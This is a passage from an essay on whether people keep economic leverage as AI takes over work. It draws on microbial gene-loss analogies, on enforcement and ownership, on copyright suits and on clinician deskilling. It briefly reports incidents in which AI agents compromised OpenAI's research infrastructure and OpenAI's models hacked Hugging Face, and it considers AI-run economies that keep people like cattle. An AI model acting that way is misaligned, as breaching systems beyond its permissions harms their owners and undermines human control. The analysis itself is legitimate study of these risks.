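Kulveit and colleagues accept that such arrangements could keep people wealthy, but they expect people to lose influence over economic decisions. They also warn that redistribution would make citizens depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes, which would give the government leverage over them.

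Ownership must also be enforced. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, so a government that wants to seize property or ignore a court needs their cooperation. If AI systems did these jobs, people's rights would depend on whether the systems obeyed the law and on who could change their instructions. Law and ownership can probably preserve people's influence only if people secure control over enforcement while their work is still needed.

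Owners can also switch their systems off. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training of its latest models stayed paused for two weeks. OpenAI could shut the service down alone because it controlled the computers.

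Rival companies find it much harder to hold back together, because any company that continues gains on the others. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Mandatory rules would reduce the advantage of continuing while others hold back, at least among companies under the same government.

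### What the biological comparison supports

In microbial communities, gene loss can stop when helpers become scarce, but this protects the function rather than any particular supplier. In the earlier example, a species' own helpers would fall from 9.8 to 0.8 per cent of the population if other organisms met 90 per cent of the need, and would disappear if they met 98 per cent. Machines that learn to do a human job are an outside supply of this kind, so they could displace even the last people performing an essential function.

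A function that machines can't take over may still need very few people. If a few hundred specialists could keep all the chip factories running, they would have great leverage, like the microbes that "shoot the moon", but billions of other people would not share it.

Most workers can stop work, which gives them a kind of leverage that microbial helpers lack. A bacterium that removes peroxide can't stop doing so to put pressure on its neighbours.

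Public writing is closer to a leaky function. People publish articles and answer questions online for other readers, but AI companies can collect the text too. Authors can put new work behind a paywall, but they can't take back the copies that companies already have. Some are suing to regain control. Butterick (2026) counts 142 such cases in the United States in *Big AI to humanity*, and is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them. The US government has sided with AI companies in one case, arguing that training on copyrighted works is fair use. If the authors win, the law will let them withhold writing that now leaks to AI companies.

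An organism can also respond to dependence by controlling its supplier. People depend on wheat and cattle, so they decide where both live and how they reproduce. An AI system that needed people would have a reason to keep some of them alive and working, but not necessarily a reason to leave them free. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an extreme AI-run economy to farm cattle, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

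### When people come to depend on AI

Leverage also depends on how well people could manage without AI, and they may get worse at this as they use it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

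That is a fall of about a fifth, in doctors who were already experienced. But the study compared different patients at different times and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in workload or patients could explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have kept the skill but looked less carefully, much as some language models fail to use knowledge they have when a tool is available. In either case, a hospital that lost the AI could, in the short term, find fewer adenomas than before its doctors started using it, which would give the AI's supplier leverage over the hospital.

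AI researchers already value their own tools highly. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep its best coding agents. These researchers are unusually heavy users and did not have to make the trade, but their answers suggest that some teams would rather lose many of their staff than their AI tools.

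People who judge AI systems can become dependent on them too. When two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, they used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that they warned that relying on these models could weaken the investigation. An investigator who can't work without a company's models has less power to challenge that company, and faults in the models could affect the findings.

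Hospitals and companies could protect human skills by having people regularly do some work without AI, just as Cheng and colleagues preserved their model's mathematical ability by including solutions written without tools in its training. But this takes time, and a firm that does it may fall behind rivals that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over. People's leverage could then weaken years before AI can do the job.
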